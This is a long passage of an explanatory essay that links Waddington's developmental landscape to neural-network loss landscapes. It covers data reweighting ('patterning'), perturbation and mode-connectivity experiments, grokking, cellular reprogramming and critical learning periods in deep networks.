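The loss at each setting of a network's weights depends on the data, the loss function, the architecture and any regularization, such as a penalty for large weights. One can usually test whether a change affects the surface by keeping the weights fixed and computing the loss before and after the change.

If ℓⱼ is the loss on example j and ρⱼ is the weight given to that example, the loss over n examples is

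L = (1/n) Σ ρⱼℓⱼ.

In the two-parameter network, half the examples have a target product of 0.5 and half have 1.5, so the valley floor lies at ab = 1, which is not the target of any example. Doubling the second half's weight in the loss moves the floor to ab = 1.17, and doubling it again moves it to 1.3. The heights contributed by the examples add up, but the position of the valley depends on all of them together.

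The same data can produce a different surface under another loss function. If the small network uses absolute error instead of squared error, the average loss is the same for every product from 0.5 to 1.5, so the narrow valley floor becomes a wide plain.

Architecture determines which directions the map has. Adding a second hidden unit to the small network opened a level path between its two valleys. Regularization can tilt a level floor, as weight decay did in the same network. In practice, weight decay can be a borderline case of shaping the surface, because AdamW shrinks the weights in a separate step instead of adding a penalty to the loss.

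The learning rate, batch size, starting weights and order of the data don't change the loss surface, but they change the path training takes across it and can determine where a run ends. In the two-parameter network, for example, large steps moved training from one minimum to another. The learning rate and batch size also change the quasi-potential, which depends on how much time SGD spends in each region of weight space.

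*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) describes how the data shape the loss landscape, which shapes training, which in turn shapes the network's internal structure. It argues that most methods for making AI systems behave as intended work by changing the data, so they affect the internal structure only indirectly. Two networks can fit the same data equally well and still behave differently on other data.

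### Predicting the response to new data

Wang and Murfet set out to choose training data that would produce a particular internal structure. They start from *susceptibility*, a measure of how strongly a property of a network responds to a small change in the data.

In the two-parameter network, raising the weight of the 1.5 examples from 1 to 1.1 moves the valley floor from 1 to about 1.024. For very small changes, the floor moves by about 0.25 times the added weight. This rule can also be used to estimate the weight needed for a chosen shift. For example, it gives an added weight of 0.2 to move the floor to 1.05, but adding 0.2 actually moves it to about 1.045.

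For a larger network, Wang and Murfet consider a cloud of weight settings around the trained one, in which settings with a low loss are more probable. Let φ be a property that varies across the cloud. In their language model, for example, φ is the rise in loss when only one attention head's weights change. Giving more weight to an example x makes settings that do badly on x less probable. The susceptibility of φ to x is therefore

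χ = −Cov(φ, ℓₓ − L),

where Cov is the covariance across the cloud. If φ tends to be high where the loss on x is unusually high, more weight on x lowers the average φ. This calculation needs only the original network, with no retraining.

The susceptibilities form a matrix χ, with a row for each property and a column for each example. If dh is a small change in the data and dμ is the resulting change in the properties, then, apart from a constant factor,

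dμ = χ dh.

Wang and Murfet invert this equation to find the smallest change in the data that should produce a chosen dμ. They call the method *patterning*. It cannot produce every dμ, because some combinations of properties stay the same however the examples are reweighted.

The method is reliable only for small changes. When the weight in the two-parameter network is raised from 1 to 4, the simple rule puts the floor at 1.75, which is higher than any example requires, while the true value is 1.3. The theory also describes a Bayesian posterior, and Wang and Murfet only hypothesise that SGD favours the same solutions.

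*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) also points out that susceptibilities are averages over a cloud of sampled parameters, so they do not show whether a response would recur if training were continued several times from the same point. Checking this requires retraining the network.

### Turning a circuit up and down

Wang and Murfet first tried to control the induction circuit, which continues repeated patterns, in a language model of the same design as Hoogland and colleagues used. They used susceptibilities for the model's 16 attention heads to find the tokens most closely tied to the circuit, many of which continued a repeated phrase. They then multiplied the loss on these tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four new networks at each weight.

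Induction heads barely formed at weight 0. At weights 2 and 4, they formed earlier than at weight 1 and became somewhat stronger. Networks at weight 1 usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those at weight 4 often had three.

The result at weight 0 is the least surprising, since a network is unlikely to learn to continue repeated phrases if doing so no longer reduces its loss. The higher weights are a better test of whether the tokens chosen using the susceptibilities were the right ones. Setting the weight to 0 also had the side effect of changing the network's responses to numbers and parts of words. In the runs compared, every altered weighting gave a higher loss on the original data than weight 1 did.

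Calculating enough susceptibilities to choose the tokens took about 500 times as much computation as training the small model once. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall for larger models.

They also changed the data by hand to alter the "body plan" that UMAP draws from susceptibilities. Replacing long runs of spaces with single spaces stunted the spacing fin. Adding long runs of closing curly brackets made a new, similar fin grow for brackets and barely changed the loss on ordinary text.

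### Two rules for brackets

The bracket experiment is closer to a cell's choice of fate. A network reads up to 40 round brackets and decides whether they are correctly nested, as in (()()). If each opening bracket is a step up and each closing bracket a step down, a correct sequence never goes below zero and ends at zero. A network could instead learn a simpler rule that only checks for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets.

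The training data contain no sequences on which the two rules disagree, such as ))((, so a network can score perfectly in training with either rule. On the missing sequences, a network that learns nesting scores 1 and a network that only counts scores 0. When researchers train many networks on the original data, some learn nesting, but more learn only to count. Architecture, regularization and starting weights affect the proportions.

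When two solutions have the same loss, the free-energy formula favours the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for examples that would raise the LLC of one solution more than the other's. They measured susceptibilities for 1,024 training sequences in the three networks that scored highest on the missing cases and the three that scored lowest. Two kinds of incorrect sequence stood out:

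- "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end.
- "Almost equal" sequences have two more brackets of one kind than of the other, and spend at least as many steps below zero as above it.

The original data had 100,000 correct and 100,000 incorrect sequences. For one new dataset, Wang and Murfet removed 36,600 incorrect sequences and added two copies each of 18,300 almost nested ones. For the other, they removed 67,100 and added four copies each of 19,000 almost equal ones. They then trained 100 networks on each dataset.

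| Training data | Intended change in LLC | Measured change in LLC | Mean accuracy on the missing cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
| More almost nested sequences | Higher for nesting | Higher for nesting, almost unchanged for counting | 0.004 |
| More almost equal sequences | Higher for counting | Lower for both, especially nesting | 0.497 |

The first change worked as planned, and all 100 networks learned to count. The second was meant to make counting more complex. It made nesting simpler instead, which also moved networks in the intended direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the LLC was 12 for nesting and 10 for counting. Raising the LLC for counting to 13 would favour nesting, but so would lowering the LLCs to 7 for nesting and 9 for counting, because only the difference matters.

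Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes were too large for the linear prediction. Another possible explanation is that the almost equal sequences made nesting simpler to check. Every such sequence goes below zero at some point, so a network that checks nesting can reject it without an exact count.

Both outcomes fit the theory that the difference in LLC affects which rule a network learns. But the new data changed much more than the LLC, so results from two datasets cannot establish that the LLC was the cause. They do show that changing the ropes, here the training data, can change which solution a run reaches, even when the solutions have the same loss on the original data.

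### The same method on a larger model

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied the method to a reward model with 9 billion parameters. Reward models score answers so that developers can train a language model to give better ones, and many score long, heavily formatted answers too highly. The researchers used susceptibilities to reweight 74,508 pairs of answers, then retrained the reward model.

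Accuracy rose from 42.4 to 56.6 per cent on tests where the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, and fell from 87.6 to 73.6 per cent on tests where the right answer had it. Overall accuracy stayed about the same. The losses on these tests had guided the reweighting, so the gain shows mainly that the method could reach its target. On a second benchmark, accuracy fell by 1.4 points. Reweighting by length alone did much worse, so the susceptibilities captured more than a preference for short answers.

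One side effect resembles interacting ropes, because the weights that corrected one bias also changed what the model learned about refusing. On test questions that sound unsafe but deserve an answer, accuracy fell by 44.1 points when the right answer had the more elaborate style. Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to a small class of training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal.

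### The same example at different times

An example's effect also depends on when the network sees it. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studies a two-layer linear network that learns the properties of living things. While the network is learning to separate animals from plants, the example "dog" helps it learn about sparrows. Later, when it is separating mammals from birds, "dog" makes sparrows harder to learn about.

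To check this, they removed "dog" for 100 epochs at different points in training. The effect on "cat" was greatest at about epoch 6,000, when the removal helped the network tell "cat" from "dog". The effect on "sparrow" peaked earlier, which is consistent with the network learning broad distinctions before fine ones.

They then trained language models with 3 million parameters and gave repeated patterns four times their usual weight for 500 steps. Doing this in the first 1,500 steps delayed or disrupted the formation of induction heads. Doing so between steps 2,000 and 2,500 made little difference to when they formed, and doing so from step 4,000 or 5,000 made them form sooner. All the runs had the same starting weights and data order, so timing explains the differences between them. The runs do not show how much the best time varies with the starting weights.

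Extra weight from the beginning helped in Wang and Murfet's experiment, but they kept it in place, so it was still there when the network became receptive. Lee and colleagues removed their extra weight after 500 steps. The loss surface then returned to its former shape, but the network was in a different place on it.

The timing differs from that in the mouse embryo. FGF4 had its greatest effect early, and the effect disappeared as cells committed, whereas extra repeated patterns helped only after some training. The latest window ended at step 5,500, before induction heads normally formed at about step 7,000, so the experiment does not show whether the network later stops responding.

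### Cells that change their own ropes

A fixed dataset does not respond to the network, and the surface stays the same throughout training. An example's influence changes as the network moves because the slope that the example contributes differs from place to place on the surface.

In an embryo, the cells change the signals. Epiblast cells release FGF4, which pushes undecided neighbours towards primitive endoderm. *A multiscale model of early cell lineage specification including cell division* considers two ways a cell's state could control this release: NANOG could increase it, or GATA6 could reduce it.

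Such feedback could help an embryo keep its tissues in proportion. When Saiz and colleagues made embryos with half or twice the usual number of cells, the proportions of epiblast and primitive endoderm stayed about the same. By contrast, a fixed dataset does not supply more repeated phrases if a network fails to learn about them, although a training programme that chose new data based on the network's progress could.

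## Experiments that disturb a training run midway

The experiments with FGF4, brackets and repeated phrases changed the landscape itself. To test whether a valley has walls, researchers have to push the ball and see whether it returns to its path. In Waddington's picture, a push near a fork should change the outcome more than the same push further downhill.

### Spemann's newts

Embryologists used a test of this kind before Waddington drew his landscape. In 1918 the German embryologist Hans Spemann swapped small pieces of tissue between newt embryos, one from the area that normally becomes brain and the other from the area that normally becomes skin. As Oxford University Press' *Autonomous Specification versus Inductive Interactions* explains, he used a dark species and a pale one so he could recognise the transplanted cells later.

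The result depended on the age of the embryos. Spemann worked during gastrulation, the stage when cells from the surface move inside and form layers. Early in this stage, each piece developed to suit its new position, so future skin became brain and vice versa. Late in the stage, each piece kept its original fate, and future brain tissue formed brain even when surrounded by skin.

Watching undisturbed embryos would not have revealed this change, because the early piece would also have become brain if left in place. A tissue's normal fate therefore does not show whether it could still become something else.

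Tissues also commit at different times. In *Induction of Embryonic Primordia by Implantation of Organizers from a Different Species*, Spemann and Mangold (1924) studied the upper lip of the opening through which cells move inside the embryo, a region that is already committed when gastrulation begins. When Mangold transplanted pieces of this lip into future skin, the pieces developed as they would have in their original position and caused the tissue around them to form a second neural tube. Spemann (1935) noted in *The Organizer-Effect in Embryonic Development* that tissue is competent to respond to this influence only for a limited time, although the ability to exert it lasts much longer. Waddington helped look for the chemicals responsible for the influence.

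### Copying a network

Researchers can copy a whole neural network and compare a disturbed copy with an undisturbed one. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained image classifiers up to a chosen step, made two copies, and finished training them with different random data orders and random image alterations. They then measured the straight-line barrier between the two trained networks, using the error rate instead of the loss, and called the network stable if the barrier was below 2 percentage points.

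Copies made before training began usually ended up so far apart that networks midway between them did no better than guessing, except in a small network for handwritten digits. Copies made later ended up connected. For two classifiers of the small CIFAR-10 pictures, this began after 1.5 and 3 per cent of training, and for two classifiers of ImageNet, a much larger collection, after 16 and 20 per cent.

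Copies split off later in training also have less time to move apart, which could have produced the same pattern. Frankle and colleagues therefore repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments, training every pair of copies for a full-length run after the split, and found practically the same barriers.

In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) combined this test with other measurements and found that the first two or three epochs determined which low-loss region a small image classifier would reach. Copies made after that point reached the same region but still labelled some test pictures differently.

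The shared region depends on which run the branches come from, not only on how long that run has trained. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) compared branches that split off from different parent runs at the same epoch and then saw the same data in the same order, and found a high barrier between them.

These tests are gentler than Spemann's. He moved tissue to a place where the surrounding signals favoured another fate, whereas a new data order uses the same pictures and favours no particular alternative. A network that passes has withstood the ordinary randomness of training, but it might still respond to a change that favours a specific outcome.

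### Changing a single weight

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) gave both copies of a network the same data in the same order and altered the weights of one copy once, so any later separation had to come from that change. In a CIFAR-10 classifier, altering a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a large barrier between the copies at the end. Changes made 0.5 per cent of the way through training had much less effect. Halfway through, only very large changes, about a tenth the size of the network's initial weights, produced a barrier.

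Reordering the neurons in one copy to match those in the other did not lower these barriers, which suggests that the copies had learned different functions. A better alignment method might still lower them, as rotations did for the transformers that Theus and colleagues aligned.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues tracked when the separation appears in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025). They made a change of size 0.0000001 at various steps and compared the copies at later ones. In one classifier, a substantial barrier appeared only if they made the change before about step 2,500 and compared the copies after that step. The copies' disagreement on test pictures followed a similar pattern. A ball nudged slightly to one side above a fork would behave like this, because the nudge makes little visible difference until the ball reaches the fork.

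The boundaries between training outcomes can be much more complicated than a single ridge. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) mapped how the final loss of a small classifier depended on its starting weights, and found a fractal pattern, with fine structure at every scale. The classifier trained on all its data at every step, so batch noise could not have caused this. With smaller steps, the curvature of the loss surface at the end of training varied smoothly with the step size, but with larger steps it became unpredictable. The sensitivity therefore comes from both the step size and the shape of the surface.

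Jiménez-González and colleagues found that sensitivity affected nearly all starting points at the learning rate that trained their network fastest, so sensitivity is not a sign that training is going badly.

Researchers often call the early phase "chaotic", which strictly implies that small gaps grow exponentially. Jiménez-González and colleagues saw such growth at some step sizes, but Kwok and colleagues did not see it in their classifiers, either in the distance between copies or in the barrier. Kwok and colleagues also found that wider, shallower networks and a longer warm-up (the opening period of small steps) made training more stable, but even together these did not remove the barriers caused by changes at the very start.

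More training does not always make a network harder to divert. Kwok and colleagues further trained versions of the language model BERT that had 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining on several language tasks. On two of the tasks, the version with the most pretraining had the largest barriers after a disturbance. This fits poorly with a picture in which the valleys only deepen, although switching to a new task also changes the loss surface.

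### What counts as coming back

After a disturbance, a training run can return to its original path but remain ahead of or behind schedule. For example, suppose a run with a step size of 0.001 in the river valley L = 50x² − 0.1y is pushed 0.1 across the river and 0.1 downstream. After 50 steps, only half a per cent of the sideways displacement is left, but the downstream lead never shrinks, so the run reaches every later point 1,000 steps early.

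A run can also return to the same function with different weights if part of the push was along a level direction that does not affect the function.

Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, found a clear difference between weights and function in language models with 124 million parameters. At step 200 of 9,536, they replaced one of the 256 rows of text in a batch with a row containing a short passage. An otherwise identical twin model was trained on the original row. They used two passages of fluent prose and one of random characters, and repeated the experiment with eight random seeds.

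The networks briefly learned the prose. Fifty steps later, for every seed, the networks that had seen one passage predicted it better than those that had seen the other. Speck and Shepard could not detect this difference by the end of training. The differences in weights grew instead. For one of the prose passages, the average distance between a network and its twin was 1.4 at step 249, 220 about halfway through training and 237 at the end. The table gives the final averages over all three passages.

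| Comparison at the end of training | Distance between weights | Loss barrier |
|---|---|---|
| A network and its twin | 235 | 0.15 |
| Two twins with different seeds | 533 | 4.93 |

A single row of text moved the weights 44 per cent as far as a change of seed did, but produced a loss barrier only 3 per cent as high. Random characters moved the weights about as far as prose did. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because symmetries inflate the distance between two networks with different seeds, and the loss midway between them is already so high that it has limited room to rise.

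The result is still hard to reconcile with a narrow valley, where the twins' weights should have come back together. It better fits a broad region where networks can be far apart and still perform almost equally well. Speck and Shepard also compared the networks' loss on other text and their internal activity, and neither depended detectably on which passage a network had seen. Networks can still differ in ways these measures miss, as Fort and colleagues' late copies did.

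### Walls made by noise

Curved paths of low loss join many trained networks, yet a training run rarely moves along them. To find out why, Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, placed image classifiers partway along such paths and continued training with SGD. The classifiers drifted back towards the ends of the paths, even though the loss was nearly level along most of the way and the drift on one stretch was towards higher loss.

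The path was level lengthwise, but the ground on either side rose more steeply near the middle of the path than near its ends. Suppose the height is ½g(y)x², where y is the position along the path, x is the distance from it, and g(y) is the curvature across it. If the noise is equally strong everywhere, the share of time spent at y is proportional to 1/√g(y). If the curvature is four times as high in the middle, the system spends half as much time there as on a stretch of the same length near an end. If ten sideways directions steepen in this way, it spends about a thousandth as much time there.

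The middle of the path is therefore a ridge on the quasi-potential, though not on the loss surface. The drift was faster with smaller batches and larger steps, as expected under this explanation, since both increase the noise. Di Carlo and colleagues also repeated Frankle and colleagues' copying experiment and found a bump in curvature even between copies made so late in training that there was little loss barrier between them. Two networks that share a basin by the straight-line test may therefore still be separated in practice.

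In the drift experiments, Di Carlo and colleagues put the classifiers back on the path every 15 steps because the classifiers otherwise drifted off in other directions. The experiments therefore do not show that an unconstrained network would return to where it started.

### Pulses during a long plateau

*Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (Lin and Wang, 2026) applies Waddington's terms directly to this kind of experiment. In grokking, a network fits its training data early, performs no better than chance on new examples for a long time, and then generalizes fairly suddenly. The long plateau leaves plenty of time to disturb the network, and the jump makes it easy to measure how much a disturbance delays generalization.

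The experiments used three tasks: deciding whether two numbers are both odd or both even, deciding whether three particular digits in a string of fifty 0s and 1s contain an odd number of 1s, and adding numbers modulo 67. Each disturbance was a 500-epoch pulse that raised or lowered the weight decay by at most 0.25 from its normal value, which was 5, 1.5 or 2 depending on the task. Training then continued under the original conditions.

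Lin and Wang started pulses every 25 epochs along the plateaus of 70 baseline runs, with ten strengths at each starting point, which gave 239,260 branches. For each branch, they recorded how much earlier or later than the baseline it generalized. They also saved the branch and baseline networks when each first reached 95 per cent test accuracy, and measured the test-loss barrier between them.

In one run of the odd-and-even task, the network fitted its training data at epoch 375 and reached 95 per cent test accuracy at about epoch 9,600. Before epoch 5,000, a pulse of stronger weight decay could speed up generalization or delay it, and a larger pulse did not reliably have a larger effect. From somewhere between epochs 5,000 and 5,500, while test accuracy was still at chance, stronger weight decay consistently sped up generalization, weaker weight decay delayed it, and larger pulses shifted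 it further. The barriers dropped towards zero at around the same time, but pulses still changed when the network generalized.

Lin and Wang call this the canalization of solution selection. In their analogy, an early push can change the ball's direction, while a late push only affects how soon it reaches the bottom.

In the odd-and-even task, the ordered response to the pulses appeared thousands of epochs before standard measures of hidden progress began to change, which happened only about 50 epochs before the test loss improved. The overall size of the weights stayed within about 4 per cent of its starting value for most of the plateau, so gradual shrinkage of the weights doesn't explain the change in response.

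Several details limit the result:

- Many runs did not have a suitable plateau. For the odd-and-even task, 105 of 1,000 runs met the criteria and Lin and Wang used the first 30. For the fifty-digit task, 24 of 508 did. They used all 16 modular addition runs, however, and these gave the most consistent results.
- The two changes need not coincide. In modular addition, the barriers were low well before the timing effects became ordered.
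- Some branches never reached 95 per cent accuracy, so they have no barrier and no measured delay. These may include the runs that the pulses diverted most.

### A valley or a sloping plain

The combination of low barriers and ordered delays would also appear on ground without walls. Without its sides, the river valley becomes the plain L = −0.1y. If the ball gets the same push of 0.1 in both directions, it again reaches every later point 1,000 steps early, and a larger push along the slope again produces a larger lead. The barrier between the pushed ball and an undisturbed one is zero because the plain has no bumps. But the ball never returns to its old course, because the sideways displacement is permanent.

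Lin and Wang also compared the directions in which the weights moved after a pulse. In three runs, branches pulsed early moved in clearly different directions from the baseline, while those pulsed 500 epochs later moved in much the same directions as the baseline for thousands of epochs. This makes it less likely that the barriers fell merely because late branches had less time to separate. But a ball displaced sideways on the plain would also keep moving in the same direction, along a parallel path, so the result is not evidence of walls.

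Another experiment by Lin and Wang suggests that the test-loss barrier is a less reliable sign of canalization. They trained networks to add modulo 97 with an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute sizes of the weights, and applied pulses to the penalty's strength. A stronger penalty again led to earlier generalization, but larger pulses had reliably larger effects only near the end of the plateau. The test-loss barrier was near zero for most of the scan, including the period before the effects reliably increased with pulse size. If a low test-loss barrier meant canalization, these networks would have been canalized almost from the start.

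The barrier in *training* loss did fall late in this experiment. Training moves over the training-loss surface, so this barrier is more relevant to a claim about walls than the test-loss barrier, and Kwok and colleagues use it for that reason. Lin and Wang report only test-loss barriers for the three main tasks.

Their results are good evidence that late pulses affect when these networks generalize more than they affect which connected region the networks reach. That is one part of what Waddington meant by canalization. Lin and Wang say that the late phase resembles "slow drift within a connected solution region", but such a region could be a plain as easily as a valley.

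To test for homeorhesis directly, researchers could push a network sideways by a known amount and measure whether its distance from an undisturbed copy shrinks. Kwok and colleagues pushed their CIFAR-10 classifiers in this way, and the distance grew as training continued.

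## Experiments that reverse commitment in cells and networks

In Waddington's drawing, a ball at the bottom of a valley has no way back up. Spemann's transplants showed when a piece of embryo stops responding to new surroundings, but not whether anything could undo the change. In 1938 he suggested a harder test, putting the nucleus of an older cell into an egg. According to *Cellular reprogramming for understanding and treating human disease*, he called this a "fantastical experiment".

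### Old nuclei in fresh eggs

In 1952, Robert Briggs and Thomas King successfully transferred nuclei into frog eggs that had no nuclei of their own. Gurdon, Elsdale and Fischberg (1958) report in *Sexually Mature Individuals of Xenopus laevis* that about 35 per cent of King and Briggs's transfers produced normal tadpoles when the nuclei came from blastulae, embryos that are still hollow balls of cells. The rate was only about 6 per cent with nuclei from a later stage.

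Gurdon (1962), in *The Developmental Capacity of Nuclei taken from Intestinal Epithelium Cells*, transplanted nuclei from specialised intestinal cells of feeding tadpoles. Of 726 first transfers, 10 (1.4 per cent) led to normal tadpoles. Development was much more abnormal than with blastula nuclei. Gurdon and Uehlinger (1966), in *"Fertile" Intestine Nuclei*, later raised some frogs made this way to fertile adulthood.

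A low success rate in nuclear transfer doesn't prove that the nuclei that failed were permanently committed. In *The transplantation of nuclei from single cultured cells into enucleate frogs' eggs*, Gurdon and Laskey transferred nuclei from skin-like cells grown in a dish, and fewer than 1 per cent of the transfers developed past the stage at which the nervous system begins to form. They then moved nuclei from the resulting early embryos into new eggs, and this second round produced nearly normal tadpoles, three of which completed metamorphosis.

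As *Understanding and Modulating Immunity With Cell Reprogramming* explains, these results meant that cells specialise by changing which genes they use, not by losing genes. Adult cells are harder to reset. *Towards Practical Conservation Cloning* reports that frog embryos cloned from adult cells usually stop developing at an early stage, and that none has become a healthy adult. In mammals, the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996 showed that an adult cell's nucleus could produce a live animal.

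### Converting cells with added genes

In 1987 Robert Davis, Harold Weintraub and Andrew Lassar made mouse fibroblasts, which are connective-tissue cells, express a single gene called MyoD, and the cells became muscle precursors. Weintraub and others later found that MyoD could also switch on muscle genes in pigment, nerve, fat and liver cell lines. On Waddington's hillside, these cells seem to cross from one valley to another without first returning to the top.

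Cells do not always cross directly from one valley to another. *In Vivo Direct Reprogramming* notes that they often pass through states resembling embryonic precursors. For example, adding two genes can turn fibroblasts into cells that can join either the liver or the intestine. The starting cells may also be less committed than they appear. *Neural crest precursors from the skin* reports that most neurons made by direct conversion come from precursor cells already present in the skin, so these cells may have started above the fork in the landscape.

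In 2006, Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka returned cells to a much earlier state. They tested 24 genes in mouse fibroblasts and found that four (Oct3/4, Sox2, Klf4 and c-Myc) were enough to produce cells resembling embryonic stem cells. Fewer than one cell in a thousand converted. This low rate could mean that only a few cells were able to convert, or that any cell could but rarely did.

In 2009 Jacob Hanna and colleagues gave the cells more time, to test whether only a few could become stem cells. They grew separate lines from single mouse immune cells and kept the four reprogramming genes active. After about 18 weeks, more than 90 per cent of the lines had produced stem cells. This is strong evidence that the capacity was not limited to a few founding cells.

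The result is weaker evidence that any one cell converts easily, because a line counts as converted as soon as one of its cells converts. If a line has a 13 per cent chance of converting each week, 92 per cent of lines will have converted after 18 weeks. In a line of a million cells, each cell needs a weekly chance of only about one in seven million to give the line that 13 per cent chance.

According to *Deterministic versus stochastic model of reprogramming*, nearly all the cells turn down their old genes and switch on some early stem-cell genes, but few stabilise the full stem-cell pattern. *Single Cell Analysis Reveals the Stochastic Phase of Reprogramming to Pluripotency* (Chung, Kolling and colleagues, 2014) describes the usual account of reprogramming, in which a long phase governed by chance is followed by a rapid, predictable one.

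### Pushing the ball or changing the ground

The added genes might push the ball uphill, lower the ridge so that random jolts can carry the ball over, or replace the surface with one that lacks the old valley. The curve V(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2 − hx, used earlier, can represent all three. With no tilt (h = 0), a ball in the left-hand valley has to climb 0.25 to reach the ridge. A push carries it over without changing the curve. A tilt of 0.3 reduces the climb to about 0.025, which makes the typical wait before a crossing thousands of times shorter when the noise has strength D = 0.025. A tilt of 0.4 removes the left-hand valley.

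These readings predict different timings. Identical cells should cross a lowered ridge at widely scattered times, but they should all leave at about the same time if their valley has vanished. Hanna and colleagues' cell lines converted at scattered times, which favours a lowered ridge. The rapid phase at the end looks more like a slope with no valley left. Both could happen in the same cell, since a stronger tilt first lowers the ridge and then removes it.

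Other evidence fits this combination. *Proliferation history and transcription factor levels drive direct conversion* cites repeated findings that cells convert more often when the added genes are more active. In simulations from *Stochasticity and the Molecular Mechanisms of Induced Pluripotency*, low noise in stem-cell genes was enough to move cells into the stem-cell state.

The idea that the cell is simply pushed uphill has the least support, because the added genes usually stay active for days or weeks and change how other genes behave throughout. Nuclear transfer comes closest of these experiments to replacing the landscape's surface, since the egg surrounds the nucleus with a new set of proteins.

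### Marks that slowly fix a state

Chemical marks on DNA and its packaging can make a gene easier or harder to switch on. *Noise-Driven Differentiation via Gene Frustration and Epigenetic Fixation* models how such marks could fix a fate. A gene's activity x runs from −1 (off) to 1 (on), and a slow variable θ stands for its marks. If no other genes affect it,

dx/dt = tanh(β(θ + c)) − x + noise, dθ/dt = ν(x − θ).

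The function tanh is S-shaped and runs from −1 to 1. β sets how sharply the gene responds, c is an outside signal, and ν sets how slowly the marks follow the gene's activity.

At first θ is zero and the gene hovers between on and off. A chance rise in x pushes θ up slightly, which pushes x up further, until the gene is stuck on. A chance fall in x leads to the gene being stuck off in the same way. By the model's formula, the two branches begin to separate after about 680 units of time when β = 10, ν = 0.001 and the noise strength is 0.05. Doubling the noise shortens this only to about 600, whereas doubling β shortens it to about 305. Chance can therefore decide a cell's fate without making the timing very irregular.

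A constant signal of 0.0008 was enough to send all the simulated cells in one test to the same fate. The equations show that changing the outcome later is much harder and depends on how long the signal lasts as well as how strong it is. Once θ has reached 1, a signal of −2 switches the gene off almost at once, but the marks switch it back on if the signal stops before θ falls below zero, which takes about 690 units of time.

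The model's landscape is −ln P at each moment, and it changes from one valley to two. According to the paper, this surface does not generate the motion. The paper's picture also adds a tilt to show the direction of time, so the long slope that resembles Waddington's is not part of the calculation.

In *Evolution of robust cell differentiation mechanisms under epigenetic feedback*, Plugers and Kaneko (2025) used an earlier model with 40 interacting genes to simulate evolution, selecting gene networks that produced many cell types. Some of these networks fluctuated chaotically until the marks pinned their genes on or off. Others had resting states that drifted as the marks changed, and a third kind quickly settled into existing resting states. When Plugers and Kaneko froze the marks of a chaotic network at different times, they found different attractors, so the cell's history had changed the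 surface.

Removing such marks can be the slow part of reprogramming. *Modeling Stem Cell Induction Processes* simulated making one chemical step ten times faster during a tenth of the treatment. This greatly increased the number of converted cells only if the step was otherwise slow.

### Commitment when every weight can change

A neural network has no marks that resist being rewritten. Anyone with access to its weights can replace them with any others, so commitment cannot mean that change is impossible. It can still mean several things that researchers can measure:

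- *The cost of retraining* is the number of steps or examples needed to reach a set standard on the new task, compared with a fresh network.
- *What survives retraining* is the old behaviour or internal structure that remains, or that returns easily.
- *The performance still within reach* is how good the retrained network can become, compared with one that never learned the old task.

Retraining a network also differs from the uphill return in Waddington's picture. A new objective normally creates a new loss surface on which the old solution has a high loss, so the network moves downhill from the first step. For cells, the rival readings differ on whether the added genes put the old state on a slope.

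Moving downhill can still be slow. Suppose the two-parameter network has learned the product ab = 1, and the target then changes to −1, which raises the loss from 0 to 2. With a step size of 0.1, a network at (2, ½) brings its loss below 0.01 in 6 steps, but one at (1.001, 0.999) needs 78, even though both start with almost the same function. The slower network moves almost straight toward the saddle at (0, 0) and spends many steps near it. A network that starts at exactly (1, 1) never gets past the saddle.

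Here the difficulty comes from the route, but it can also come from a flat loss surface at the start. Suppose a network outputs tanh w and the target is now −0.9. The loss is higher at w = 5 than at w = 1, but the slope is about 2,000 times smaller. A third possibility is that training goes smoothly but ends at weights that give a low loss on the training examples and bad answers on new ones.

### Networks that start with blurred pictures

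Kittens that grow up with one eye covered can permanently lose much of the sight in that eye. Biologists call the time when this can happen a critical period. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for a similar period in image classifiers. They first trained the networks on CIFAR-10 pictures blurred by shrinking them from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging them again. After a varying number of epochs, they switched to sharp pictures and trained for another 160 epochs.

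If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was up to three times as high as without it. Forty epochs of blur did the most harm when they began around epoch 30, and had little or no effect late in training. Turning the pictures upside down left no lasting deficit. Replacing them with random noise did less harm than blurring them, perhaps because a network trained on blurred pictures learns to do without fine detail.

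Achille and colleagues rejected the idea that the network had fallen into a bad attractor. They argued that it would then either escape and recover fully or stay and perform badly, but the damage increased smoothly with the length of the blur. They suggested instead that training passes through narrow, highly curved regions early on and becomes trapped in a wide valley beyond them. But many valleys of slightly different quality could also produce a smooth increase, so this result doesn't rule out attractors in general.

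Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, reproduced the deficit. In this setup, the learning rate shrinks by 3 per cent each epoch. After 100 epochs of blur it is below 5 per cent of its starting value, so the network has to recover with very small steps. Resetting the learning rate when training switched to sharp pictures nearly removed the deficit. A similar deficit, caused by starting on only 1,000 pictures, disappeared entirely.

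Achille and colleagues had also seen a critical period with a constant learning rate, but that rate was 0.001, a fiftieth of their usual starting value. Pawlak found that larger restarts led to better recovery. Much of the apparent permanence therefore came from how the network was retrained. The remedy is less effective when only some classes start out corrupted, because the network may confuse those classes while its overall accuracy stays high.

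### When early learning changes the stopping point

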